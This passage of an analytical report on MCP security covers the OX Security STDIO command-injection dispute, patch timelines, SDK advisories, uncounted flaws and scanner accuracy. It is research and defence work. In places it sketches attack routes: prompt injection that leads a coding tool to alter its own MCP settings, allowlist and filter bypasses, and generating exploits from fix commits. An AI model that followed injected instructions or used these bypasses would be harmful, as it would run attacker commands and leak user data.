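The argument about who is responsible for MCP flaws became public in April 2026, when OX Security traced vulnerabilities in ten products to one feature of the protocol's official SDKs, the STDIO transport. It is named after the standard input and output streams that a program uses to exchange text with whatever started it.

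A client that uses STDIO needs a command and a list of arguments. A typical command might be "npx", which downloads and runs a JavaScript package, with the name of the server's package as an argument. The client passes the command and arguments to the SDK, which starts the program and then exchanges MCP messages with it. The SDK doesn't check whether the command starts an MCP server. If somebody enters a command that deletes files, the SDK will run it before the connection fails.

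This is a vulnerability when someone other than the computer's owner can supply or alter the entry. It matters little when the owner enters the command, since they could run the same command in a terminal. Before the fix, for example, any logged-in user of LibreChat, a chat application that several people can share, could run commands as root inside its container with a single request, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22252*.

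Seven of the nine client records in the corrected list follow this pattern, and all of them predate OX's disclosure. Flowise, WeKnora and MCPJam Inspector also let the wrong people choose which server to start. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68433* (2025) explains that the code editor Zed read MCP settings from a file inside each project, so just opening an attacker's project could run the attacker's commands. The last two records are for Dive, a desktop application. One flaw let a web link install a server without proper confirmation. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66580* (2025) describes the other, in which a script hidden in a diagram could add a malicious server when the user clicked on it.

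The remaining two client flaws are in mcp-cli and TUUI, another desktop application. The TUUI flaw nearly fits the same pattern. NVD's *CVE-2025-66562* describes a script in a displayed chart that could reach an internal interface for starting processes. Injection is common among the client records largely because clients normally need to start programs.

### What OX Security found

OX groups the attacks into four families. In the simplest, an attacker types a command into the web interface of an AI framework that requires no login. The second gets around the limits that products such as Flowise had already placed on commands. The third uses prompt injection to make a coding tool change its own MCP settings. The fourth distributes a malicious server through a public directory, and OX reports that nine of the 11 directories it tried accepted its test entry.

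OX also says that it ran commands on six live production platforms and made more than 30 private disclosures. Its page announces ten CVEs:

| Product | CVE | Attack | Status given by OX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Web interface | Reported |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Settings, with a login | Patched |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Web interface, no login | Reported |
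| Fay Framework | CVE-2026-30618 | Web interface, no login | Reported |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Web interface, open registration | Patched |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Web interface, no login | Reported |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-33224 | Web interface, no login | Reported |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Bypass of a list of allowed commands | Warning |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Prompt injection | Reported |
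| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Interception that changes the transport type | Patched |

The ten rows contain nine distinct identifiers because CVE-2026-33224 appears for both Bisheng and Jaaz. One of the two entries is probably a misprint, since separate products with separate code should not share a number. The page's summary lists both Windsurf and Cursor under "zero-click" prompt injection, but a later passage describes Windsurf as the only coding tool that an attacker could exploit without any action by the user.

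None of the nine identifiers is among the 24 from He and colleagues. All ten products are applications or frameworks that use MCP, and none is the MCP project's own code.

### Whose flaw it is

OX argues that the flaw is "an architectural design decision" in the official SDKs and that developers who build on them unknowingly inherit it. It asked Anthropic to restrict the SDKs to running either commands declared in a manifest or commands on an approved list. OX says either change would protect every downstream product at once.

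Anthropic declined and, by OX's account, called the behaviour "expected", described the STDIO model as a secure default and said that cleaning the input was the developer's job. OX is a party to the dispute, so its summary may not represent Anthropic's reasoning fairly. Tom's Hardware also reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "expected". OX describes the protocol as "created and maintained by Anthropic" and directs its demands to Anthropic, although the company had already donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation.

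The security company ARMO took a position close to Anthropic's. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, ARMO argues that using STDIO is no more dangerous than installing a package with npm, the JavaScript package manager, and that teams should treat MCP servers with the same care. Patch Day Alert disagrees, arguing that a designer whose default leads to the same flaw in many products bears some responsibility for it. It adds that the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative also regards the flaw as systemic.

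ARMO's comparison works for a developer who installs a server on their own laptop, but less well for LibreChat or Langchain-Chatchat, where the machine's owner may not know the person who supplies the command. Few web applications would let a visitor install an arbitrary npm package on the host, and the applications in OX's table shouldn't have let users do the equivalent with MCP servers.

The fixes mostly support Anthropic's claim that product developers can solve the problem themselves. LibreChat, WeKnora and Zed all released patches without waiting for a change to the SDKs. Zed now checks whether project folders are trusted. An SDK could hardly do this, because it receives only the command and not the history of the file that contained it.

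An approved list of commands would probably also protect less than OX suggests. OX's table includes Upsonic, which had such a list, but the attack used two permitted programs, npm and npx, whose arguments can make them run other code. Flowise had a similar problem with a list of forbidden options. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56274*, its filter blocked "npx -y" but not "npx --yes", which means the same thing, and did not block "docker build". A manifest would be stricter, but somebody would still have to control who could write it, since in the Zed case the attacker wrote the settings file.

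The repeated failures do support a narrower version of OX's argument, that a safer default in the SDKs could have made the simplest attacks harder, though it would not have stopped every attack. Developers of at least a dozen unrelated products passed untrusted settings to a function that runs commands, and Flowise's later attempt to filter those settings was incomplete. Anthropic's position is a reasonable account of where each bug lies, but a less convincing reason to leave the default alone.

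### How the dispute changes the official share

Adding OX's nine identifiers to the corrected list gives 32 records. The MCP project's share depends on who is assigned responsibility for the STDIO flaws, and on whether responsibility for the earlier cases in LibreChat, WeKnora, Flowise, Zed, Dive and MCPJam Inspector is assigned the same way.

| Who is charged | OX's nine records | OX's nine and the seven earlier ones |
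|---|---|---|
| The products | 5 of 32 (16%) | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Both: the products keep their records and the protocol gets one more | 6 of 33 (18%) | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| The protocol, with one record replacing the product records | 6 of 24 (25%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| The protocol, charged once for every product record | 14 of 32 (44%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |

The first row matches how the CVE list treats these flaws now. The programme's rules prescribe separate identifiers when developers have a secure way to use a specification, so in practice the assigners have sided with Anthropic. A single record for the protocol would raise the project's share mainly by removing other records from the total. The last row counts the same design decision against the project up to 16 times, so it measures blame rather than distinct flaws.

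## How long fixes take

Shi and colleagues found that fixes for MCP server flaws arrived an average of 37.3 days after the first public report. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covered software of all kinds and found that 97.1% of flaws had a fix before the CVE record came out. These findings can both be true because the two studies compared fix dates with different events, and *Pocevolve* looked only at flaws that had a fix.

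### Four intervals

| Interval | What it measures | Where the dates are |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to fix | How quickly the maintainer acts | Correspondence, or a timeline that the finder publishes |
| Public report to fix | How long attackers can read about a flaw with no fix | GitHub issues, advisories and commits |
| Fix to CVE publication | How long attackers can study the fix before most users hear of the flaw | Commits and CVE records |
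| Fix to installation | How long users keep running the vulnerable version | The users' own systems |

MCP Inspector, the project's tool for testing servers, includes a local program that starts MCP servers. Before version 0.14.1, this program didn't check who was sending it commands, so a malicious web page could make it run software on a developer's machine (CVE-2025-49596). The security firm Oligo reported the flaw privately in April 2025. The maintainers released version 0.14.1 on 13 June, the same day the CVE record came out, so there was no public wait for a fix. The fix took between 44 and 73 days, depending on when in April Oligo reported the flaw.

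Coordinated disclosure is designed to produce that zero, because the first public report is usually the maintainer's own advisory, which appears with the fix or after it. A maintainer who took a year to act on a private report would still have a public wait of zero if the fix and advisory came out together, and a negative wait if the fix came out first.

The time between public disclosure and a fix is longer when coordination fails or nobody attempts it. A user may describe a bug in a public GitHub issue without realising that it is a vulnerability. A finder may also publish after giving up on a maintainer or when a deadline expires. When OX Security disclosed its STDIO findings, for example, it listed six of the ten products as "Reported", with no patch.

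### Fixing times for 53 server flaws

Shi and colleagues measured the public wait. They took the earliest public report of each flaw as its disclosure date and counted the days to the fixing commit. If a flaw had no fix, they counted the days to the end of their data collection instead, and called this the exposure time. They also sorted the maintainers' reactions into four groups:

| Maintainer's response | Flaws | Share of 53 |
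|---|---|---|
| High-priority mitigation | 33 | 62.3% |
| Low-priority mitigation | 8 | 15.1% |
| Responded, but no mitigation | 9 | 17.0% |
| No response | 3 | 5.7% |

Maintainers had mitigated 41 of the 53 flaws, after an average of 37.3 days. The other 12 were still open and had been public for an average of 92.3 days.

Shi and colleagues call the response "generally slow and inadequate". That seems harsh on the maintainers, since all but three of the flaws got some reaction. However, the average of 37 days is counted from after the flaw was public. It would comfortably meet the common 90-day disclosure deadline, but that deadline applies while a flaw is still secret.

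The average probably combines many very short waits with some long ones. Flaws that went through coordinated disclosure had little or no wait, while the wait for the 18 flaws that the team found in public GitHub issues began when somebody posted them. If about half of the 41 fixes had arrived on the day of disclosure, the rest would have taken around 75 days on average. The team reports only means, and a few very old issues could also have raised the average a lot.

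The average fix changed 203.6 lines of code across 5.5 functions and 3.3 files. Maintainers rewrote the vulnerable code more safely in 19 cases and added code to check or clean the input in 17. They removed the feature in three cases and isolated it from the rest of the system in two.

These numbers are weak evidence of how much work fixes take. A single commit that combines a fix with unrelated changes can raise an average over 41 cases, and coding agents can now write a 200-line patch quickly. The paper treats the numbers as a sign that fixes take a lot of work, which also supports its case for a defence that needs no code changes.

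Four of the 41 mitigated flaws remained exploitable despite their fixes. Together with the 12 unmitigated flaws, that left 16 of the 53 (30%) open at the end of the study.

Attackers could still bypass the Markdownify maintainer's first filter for CVE-2025-5276, an SSRF flaw with a CVE record from May 2025. According to a user's comment, the filter had inherited every known bypass from the project it came from. For such a flaw, the study stops counting time at the first fixing commit, even if attackers can still bypass it, so the team writes "mitigation" instead of "fix".

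For flaws with no fix, Shi and colleagues propose a stopgap called SpellSmith, which adds security warnings to a tool's description and asks the model to reconsider each call before sending it. In their tests on GPT-4o, it reduced the success rate of individual attack attempts from 57% to 0.04%. Asking the model to reconsider, without changing the descriptions, reduced the rate to 2.2%. SpellSmith could help users who are waiting for a maintainer to release a fix, but it doesn't stop an attacker who sends requests to the server without going through a model.

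### Why the average understates the wait

An average fix time that counts only fixed flaws leaves out the flaws that have waited longest. Suppose a study follows five flaws. Maintainers fix three after 5, 10 and 40 days, and the other two are still open after 60 and 90 days when the study ends. The mean for the fixed flaws is (5 + 10 + 40) / 3 = 18.3 days, although two of the five have already waited at least 60 days.

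Statisticians call the two open flaws censored, meaning that their waits are longer than 60 and 90 days by an unknown amount. The Kaplan–Meier method, which comes from medical survival studies, makes use of this partial information. Each time a fix arrives, the method multiplies the share of flaws still open by the fraction that stayed open past that day:

| Day | Open just before | Fixed that day | Estimated share still open |
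|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40 |

The share of flaws still unfixed first drops below half on day 40, so the estimated median wait for a fix is 40 days. The median for the three fixed flaws alone is 10 days.

Sorting the waits would give the same median for these five flaws. The method is needed when some flaws went public shortly before the study ended. A sixth flaw that was still open after 20 days would count among the open flaws on days 5 and 10 but not on day 40, because nobody knows whether it lasted that long.

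A Kaplan–Meier estimate for the MCP flaws would need to know how long each of the 53 was open, but the published averages allow cruder estimates. The fixed flaws were open for a total of 41 × 37.3 = 1,529 days and the unfixed ones for 12 × 92.3 = 1,108 days, which makes 2,637 days. If maintainers had fixed all 12 open flaws on the day the study ended, the mean time to fix for all 53 would be 2,637 / 53 = 49.8 days, so the true mean is at least that long.

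The other estimate assumes that every open flaw has the same chance of being fixed on any given day. The expected wait is then the total time the flaws were open divided by the number of fixes, 2,637 / 41 = 64 days, with a median of about 45. This is probably still too low, because a maintainer who has left a flaw open for three months is less likely to fix it the next day than one who has just learned of it, and some of the 12 unfixed flaws may never be fixed.

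### From fix to CVE publication

Tran and colleagues began with all 359,627 records on the CVE list on 22 June 2026. Of these, 31,935 linked to a patch on GitHub, and the team retrieved the patches for 26,803. They counted the days from the earliest patch commit until the CVE record was published. The median was 18 days and the mean 147, so a minority of records came out very long after the patch.

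An invented case shows how this fits with the MCP figures. A user reports a flaw in a public issue on day 0, the maintainer commits a fix on day 37, and the CVE record appears on day 55. Shi and colleagues would record a public wait of 37 days. Tran and colleagues would record a fix 18 days before disclosure, because they treat CVE publication as the moment a flaw becomes public. The 12 unfixed MCP flaws could not appear in Tran and colleagues' data, which covers only flaws with a patch to retrieve. The 97.1% therefore describes the order in which patches and CVE records appear, and doesn't show that most flaws are fixed promptly.

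An early fix helps users who update regularly, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw. Tran and colleagues built a system that writes working exploits from fixing commits, without needing an advisory. In its best configuration it succeeded on 85.3% of 190 known JavaScript flaws, and no configuration cost more than about 25 cents per flaw on average. The test covered five types of flaw, three of which (command injection, code injection and path traversal) are common in MCP servers. An 18-day gap gives an attacker plenty of time to use a tool like this.

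Users may also miss a fix that has no CVE identifier yet. On 30 September, Barnes (2026) reported in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* that two packages for Laravel, a framework for building websites in PHP, had security fixes and advisories but no CVE identifiers. He warned that scanners relying on CVEs might not flag the old versions.

### A leak between clients in the TypeScript SDK

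A flaw in the official TypeScript SDK could cause a server built with the SDK to send one client's data to another. This fix may have taken longer, coming at least nine months after a public report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By about 8 May 2025 | Users have opened two public issues that the CVE record later cites |
| 4 February 2026 | The project publishes an advisory for CVE-2026-25536, with a fix in version 1.26.0 |
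| 1 April 2026 | mcp-handler, a package that uses the SDK, has its own advisory |
| 2 October 2026 | The project fixes a similar leak in the SDK's newer 2.x line |
| 20 October 2026 | The project publishes the advisory for the 2.x leak |

Tenable's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists GitHub issues 204 and 243 among its references, and both were opened at least 272 days before the advisory was published. GitHub numbers a project's issues and code changes in one sequence, so both issues came before number 465, the change that prepared version 1.11.1 (Ecosyste.ms, *GitHub / modelcontextprotocol/typescript-sdk issues and pull requests*). Snyk's *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk vulnerabilities* dates that version to 8 May 2025.

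This may or may not count as a public wait of 272 days, depending on what the issues described. If a user reported only that a server misbehaved with two clients, the maintainers may not have recognised a security flaw until much later. Studies that measure from the earliest public report have to make this judgement for every case.

The fix then had to reach the software built on the SDK. GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) reproduces the project's advisory of 4 February. OSV's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026), published 56 days later, reports that mcp-handler versions before 1.1.0 still accepted the vulnerable SDK. A developer could install both packages without a warning or error from the package manager.

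The project maintains more than one release line of each SDK, so it has to release some fixes twice. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) lists two fixed versions for a single flaw, 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. The TypeScript SDK's 1.x line had been safe from the client leak since February, but versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 had a similar leak.

### The October 2026 advisories

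The project published the advisory for the 2.x leak and four others on 20 October 2026. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) summarises all five. They all concern connections over HTTP, so servers that communicate through standard input and output are unaffected.

| CVE | Severity | Flaw | What developers must do besides updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-111770 | High | One client's response can go to another | Create a separate server object for each request or session |
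| CVE-2026-111771 | Medium | A server accepts login tokens issued for a different service | Turn on a new check and supply the data it needs |
| CVE-2026-111768 | High | One request can use up the server's memory | Set a limit on the size of tool input |
| CVE-2026-111769 | Medium | A client that follows a redirect can send secrets to another site | Nothing |
| CVE-2026-111767 | High | A client can reach another session's experimental tasks | Nothing |

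The response leak happens because every client numbers its requests from 0, so two clients will often use the same number at the same time. If a developer created one server object at startup and shared it between clients, the SDK could match a response to the wrong request. The project's example code for four web frameworks used this pattern until the fix, so developers who followed it probably had the flaw.

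According to KIberblick, the update alone changes nothing for three of the five flaws. The project's release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *MCP TypeScript SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026), suggest that this is true of only two. After the update, the SDK no longer allows a server object to be shared, which stops the response leak. But an affected server then stops working properly, often from the second request on, until the developer restructures the code, so a developer in a hurry may well go back to the old version.

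The other two protections are off by default. Any server that updates without changing its settings will still accept the wrong tokens and can still crash on a single large request, which an attacker can send without logging in. A scanner that checks only version numbers would report both flaws as fixed.

The token check is particularly easy to get wrong. The developer has to tell the SDK which service tokens should be for, and also change the code that reads each token so that it passes on which service that token is for. With only the first change, the server rejects every request. According to Releasebot, developers who use the Express web framework must also update a separate package. The older version of that package ignores the new setting, so the server doesn't check which service a token is for, though TypeScript's type checker would normally flag the mistake.

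GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) describes an earlier DNS rebinding flaw that also left work to developers. Those with a custom Express setup had to add the missing check themselves after updating. In each case, the maintainers had to choose between protecting everyone at once and keeping existing servers running. They chose to break insecure servers to fix the response leak, but favored compatibility when handling the tokens and the memory limit.

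The fixes came out in versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 on 2 October, 18 days before the advisories. That gap matches the median that Tran and colleagues found for software in general. During those 18 days, the release notes described the token check and the input limit as new options, which gave developers little reason to turn them on. Anyone looking for flaws could read the same notes and the code they described.

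Attackers also had hints from the Python SDK. GitLab's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026), published on 16 July, describes essentially the same mistake with experimental tasks, 78 days before the TypeScript fix. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* also includes a Python counterpart to the redirect flaw. Each SDK's flaw has its own identifier and fixing time, and neither fixing time includes the period between the project describing a mistake in one SDK and fixing it in the other.

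### From fix to installation

No public database records when users install a fix. For an SDK flaw, each server's developer must first adopt the new SDK version, and users must then get the new version of the server. How long this takes depends heavily on how the client starts the server.

*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes tests by the security company Corelight. An administrator's workstation was configured to use one exact release of an MCP server. Over five weeks, that server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including the MCP SDK. The launcher downloaded the named release but selected its dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the environment.

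Installation methods that automatically pull in new packages can deliver an SDK fix within days, but they can deliver malicious code just as easily. Zorz notes that a hijacked package may be available for only minutes or hours, and that a worm hit MCP-themed Python packages in June 2026. Corelight reviewed 35 servers and found that the recommended installation methods for 23 of them could pull in new packages this way.

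Corelight also froze five servers, together with all their packages. Nothing changed over two weeks and 457 starts, but frozen software doesn't receive fixes either. When the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. James Lagermann, who ran the tests, has the servers he maintains checked for vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if one turns up. Few people who run a free server on a laptop are likely to do the same.

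Updating can't help if the maintainer has abandoned the server. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install deprecated MCP servers they know from their training data, and that high-severity flaws in those servers are not being fixed.

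## Flaws that never receive a CVE

Of the 53 server flaws that Shi and colleagues studied, the 18 from public GitHub issues (34%) had no CVE record.

The real share for those servers is probably higher. The 35 CVE records could come from any open-source MCP server, but the team searched for issues in only 100 popular repositories. If each of the 25 security advisories in those repositories matches a different CVE record, the popular servers had 25 flaws with a CVE and 18 (42%) without one. The team also searched only for the word "security" and variants of "vulnerable", so it would have missed an issue that described a tool reading files outside its folder without using any of those words.

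A much larger search found a similar share of flaws without CVE identifiers. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 39,884 repositories with a system that traces tool arguments through the source code to dangerous operations. An AI agent then rewrites a prompt until the attack works. The system confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, all of which the team reported to the developers. When the paper came out in May 2026, 67 had CVE identifiers and 39 (37%) did not, though some of the 39 may have received one since. The team coordinated the CVE requests, so the share without identifiers is probably larger when finders only report a flaw to the developer.

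Those 67 identifiers are nearly three times as many as He and colleagues list in total. They also exceed the "over 40" that Forkast still gave as the 2026 total in August. The paper prints placeholders instead of CVE numbers, so readers can't check from it alone how far the sets overlap. In its main example, the desktop-control agent bytebot inserted a file path into a command that it ran as root, so a crafted path gave an attacker full control of the container.

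### How a flaw stays unnumbered

If a user describes a flaw in a public issue and nobody asks a CNA for an identifier, the issue may be the only record. When maintainers fix a flaw without disclosing it, the only trace may be a commit whose message doesn't mention security. A search of issues and advisories, like the one by Shi and colleagues, would miss that commit.

In an abandoned project, there may be nobody to confirm a flaw or request a CVE identifier. *Exposed by Design* reports that most MCP server authors are individual developers, many of whom have no security contact or process for handling reports. Some developers fixed flaws within 24 hours, others didn't answer for weeks, and a few had abandoned code that was still running on public servers.

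Flaws in official code can also go without a CVE. In June 2025, Trend Micro reported an SQL injection in the SQLite reference server, an Anthropic example of how to connect a database. Anthropic had already archived the repository and planned no fix, but archiving doesn't remove the flaw from copies that developers have made. The 24 records of He and colleagues include no SQL injection, although the team also checked its list against reports from Trend Micro. A CNA may have assigned the flaw a CVE since then.

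The operator of a hosted service can fix a flaw for everyone at once. Users have nothing to install, so the operator has little reason to publish a record. Hosted servers can also disappear quickly. Of the 464 that *Exposed by Design* confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. A vulnerable server may be offline before its owner reads the report, and the same code may reappear at another address.

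Other flaws have a GitHub advisory but may have no CVE. *Exposed by Design* reports 68 flaws and mentions no CVE numbers for them. When the paper came out, 19 of the advisories were public and the other 49 were under a 90-day embargo.

### TrendAI's scan of 19,000 repositories

Somebody already knew about each of these flaws. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser searched over 19,000 open-source MCP server repositories with AI agents to estimate how many flaws nobody had found. This is the TrendAI scan that Forkast attributes to the Zero Day Initiative.

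| Step | Possible flaws left |
|---|---|
| An agent using Google's Gemini read the source code and flagged possible vulnerabilities | 17,558 |
| The same model, with a more critical prompt, removed obvious errors | Just over 15,000 |
| The researchers drew a random sample | 2,287 |
| An agent using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the sample against the source code | 438 |
| The researchers reviewed what was left by hand | 93 |

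After three rounds of automated checks, 438 flags remained, and only 21% of them were exploitable flaws. In 56%, the agent had ignored the context. For example, it flagged an SQL injection that let an attacker write to a database when the server already let any user do that. Another 17% were about missing authentication, which the researchers had told the agent to ignore because so few MCP servers have any. About 5% were real flaws but unlikely to be exploited.

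Oliveira and Fiser then estimated the total. They divided 93 by 2,287 to get 4.1%, multiplied this by 19,000 repositories and got about 770, with a range of 600 to 1,650. But the 4.1% is a share of flags, not of repositories. It should be multiplied by the number of flags from which they drew the sample:

93 / 2,287 × 15,000 = 610

The same correction changes the range to roughly 470 to 1,300. These figures also count flaws, whereas the article's summary presents its range as a number of repositories. The 93 confirmed flaws were in 68 repositories, an average of 1.4 each, so 610 flaws would probably be in fewer than 450 repositories, or at most 2.4% of the total, compared with the published 3.1% to 8.6%.

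The true number could be higher than the corrected range. The researchers did not check the 1,849 sampled flags that the Claude agent rejected, and assumed that the agent had caught between 60% and 100% of the real flaws. If one in 20 of the rejected flags were exploitable, that would add 92 flaws to the 93 and double the estimate. The range also leaves out real flaws that the Gemini agent never flagged or that the second step removed.

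TrendAI's other report counted 95 CVEs in MCP servers for 2025, which allows a rough comparison with the CVE list. If maintainers had fixed all 95, so that none remained in the scanned code, the list would cover 95 of 705 flaws, or 13%. The ends of the corrected range give 17% and 7%. Some of the 95 may not be MCP flaws, and others may have been unfixed and so counted twice, but these errors are too small to change the conclusion that the CVE list had missed most exploitable flaws in open-source servers. Oliveira and Fiser don't report how many of their 93 they disclosed to maintainers or how many received identifiers.

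### 253 flaws in 118 servers

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tested servers with a fuzzer, a program that runs software with many different inputs and monitors what happens. For each tool, a language model reads the description, selects relevant checks from a set of 74 and writes some initial inputs. The fuzzer then varies these inputs, usually for 60 seconds. Without using the language model, it reports a possible flaw if the tool performs a forbidden operation or accepts an input it should refuse.

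One server in the study has a tool that takes screenshots of webpages. The server checks only that the address is valid, so an address starting with "file:" makes it return a picture of a file on its own disk. The call finishes normally, so an ordinary fuzzer that looks for crashes would not detect the flaw.

The fuzzer reported 508 possible flaws in 273 servers. After reproducing them and reading the code, the team rejected 103 as not vulnerable and removed 152 duplicates. The remaining 253 were in 118 servers:

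| Class | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection | 58 |
| SSRF | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 |

Many of these flaws might not qualify for a CVE. In reflected output, a tool returns part of its input without neutralising any code in it, which matters mostly if a browser displays the result. Log injection lets an attacker forge log entries by adding line breaks to an argument, and the paper rates it as low-impact when the log is only for debugging. These two classes make up 173 of the 253 flaws (68%). The other 80 amount to about 29 per 100 servers tested, compared with 16 per 100 in *Exposed by Design*.

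The paper reports no CVE identifiers for the 253 flaws and doesn't describe reporting them to the servers' maintainers. The only disclosure it mentions concerns a separate weakness in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. A few of the flaws may already have identifiers, since the tested servers include Markdownify and xcode-mcp-server, both of which have CVE records. For most of the others, probably no one has asked a CNA for an identifier.

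The 43% rate of verified flaws can't be generalized to all MCP servers. Ananto and colleagues started with 1,404 repositories that had at least ten GitHub stars and offered tools, but only 273 ran and returned a successful result. Many of the rest needed an account, a database or another outside service. The fuzzer also misses flaws in the servers it can run. Three identical runs each produced 427 to 436 possible flaws before the manual check, but only 342 appeared in all three.

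### Different searches, different flaws

| Class | He and colleagues, 23 CVE records, regrouped by cause | Shi and colleagues, 53 flaws, 18 without a CVE | Oliveira and Fiser, 93 flaws | Ananto and colleagues, 253 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command or code injection | 43% | 55% | 22.5% (remote code execution) | 1% |
| Path traversal | 22% | 17% | 19% | 25% |
| SQL injection | 0% | 4% | 26% | 0% |
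| Missing or faulty access control | 13% | 11% | 7.5% (authentication bypass) | Not tested |

Path traversal has a similar share in all four datasets, so the CVE record probably represents it fairly well. SQL injection is the most common class in TrendAI's scan but hardly appears in the CVE record. At the rate TrendAI found, Shi and colleagues would have about 14 SQL injection cases instead of two.

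The difference may come from how flaws are found and which ones are reported. TrendAI sampled flags at random from thousands of repositories, including many that no security researcher would choose to examine. A flaw gets a CVE only if someone thinks it is worth reporting, and a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a user's computer is more obviously worth reporting than one that lets an attacker alter a query in a tool built to query databases. TrendAI's agents may also have been better at recognising SQL injection than other flaws.

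The zero in the last column probably reflects the test conditions. About 20% of the Python repositories and 15% of the JavaScript ones in the team's wider collection contain code that queries a database. But a server that needs a database usually returns an error when it doesn't have one, so the fuzzer could not test these servers properly.

### Why scanner alerts are not a count of flaws

Automated scanners produce far larger numbers than any of these studies. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, collected 64,611 MCP servers and found that existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers risky. The team checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. The scanners also gave inconsistent results.

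Pooling scanners' results can produce a figure like this almost by itself. If a server counts as risky whenever any scanner flags it, five scanners that each flagged a random half of all servers would together flag 96.9%. Halving the figure to allow for false alerts wouldn't give the share of vulnerable servers either, because a server with ten alerts may have five real flaws and one with a single alert may have none.

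Ananto and colleagues ran their own fuzzer and five other tools on their 273 servers, and the results show how little scanners' findings can overlap. A review by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119 servers and the fuzzer flagged 118, but only 71 servers were flagged by both. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 51. At least one of the six tools flagged 206 of the 273 servers (75%).

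Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a flaw. On a server that connects to Google Workspace, the code scanner CodeQL raised 59 alerts for issues such as logging variables with sensitive-sounding names. Cisco's scanner raised five, partly because its rules match words that describe what a tool can do, such as sending email. The fuzzer raised none, but it had no Google account and could run only one of the server's tools successfully.

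Even a working exploit may not indicate a flaw. When Ananto and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on the 273 servers, it confirmed 11 exploits, but four were in tools whose purpose is to run code supplied by the caller. Sun and colleagues, who created VIPER-MCP, exclude such tools from their definition of a vulnerability, so the system's automated judge doesn't always apply that definition.

The share of false alerts varies widely too. *Same Name, Different Server* checked 294 of its scanner's findings and judged 165 (56%) correct, counting undecidable cases as wrong. It sampled 42 findings from each of seven classes, so rare and common classes count equally in the 56%. In TrendAI's scan, about 4% of the sampled flags passed both later checks.

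Depending on the search, the share of servers with a problem ranges from nearly all to fewer than one in 300:

| Search | What counts | Servers or repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, existing scanners | A "risky" rating | Up to 64,611 | 96.89% |
| Ananto and colleagues, six tools | A flag from any tool | 273 | 75% |
| Ananto and colleagues, fuzzer only | A flaw verified by hand | 273 | 43% |
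| Oliveira and Fiser, corrected | An exploitable flaw, by extrapolation | About 19,000 | Up to 2.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | A flaw with a working exploit | 39,884 | At most 0.27% |

The low figures are not reliable estimates of the true rates either. Sun and colleagues looked for only three classes of flaw and counted a flaw only if a complete attack succeeded, so their 0.27% is closer to a minimum.

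A clean scan result can mislead as much as an alert. In *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, Schipper (2026) describes his own scanner, which puts 63% of 74,101 servers in its lowest risk band. He says most dashboards show the same green label whether a scanner read the code and found nothing or never read it. His site had 1,944 servers with good grades whose source it had not analysed, and it labels these "insufficient evidence". The backlog of unanalysed servers is likely to grow, since the number of new repositories containing an MCP server rose from 2,539 in February 2026 to 12,621 in August.

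## Why many prompt-injection flaws have no CVE

Most of the flaws without CVEs described so far are ordinary bugs that nobody reported to a CNA. Prompt-injection flaws are harder to assign CVEs to, even when they are well known. A prompt injection is text that a language model is given as data but follows as instructions, such as a sentence in an email that makes an assistant forward the user's files. Every program involved may have worked as its developers intended, in which case there is no faulty line of code to describe in a CVE record.

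The CVE rules don't exclude prompt-injection flaws, and one database lists 29 CVE records under that weakness type. A flaw is much more likely to get a CVE if someone can name one product whose maker could have prevented the harm. That is often difficult with MCP because the client, server and model tend to come from different organisations.

### What the rules say

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers both exploitable weaknesses in a product and conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one. An assistant that sends a private file to a stranger easily fits the second part, since hardly any user would permit that.

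Several other rules favour assigning an identifier. A CNA must not refuse to assign one solely because the product uses AI. If the product's supplier decides that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree. A CNA that can't decide after a good-faith effort whether something is a vulnerability should still assign an identifier, so that people have a name for the "vulnerability-like" issue.

The obstacles are in the narrower rules:

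- A record must name at least one product that is affected or may be.
- Getting past a defence that is inherently imperfect normally doesn't count as a vulnerability. This probably covers most filters that look for injected instructions.
- General-purpose code that is malicious on purpose never counts.
- A CNA may decide that a widely known, consistently documented default setting is not a vulnerability. It normally shouldn't count a well-documented risk that an authorised user accepted by changing a setting.

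### Three cases under the rules

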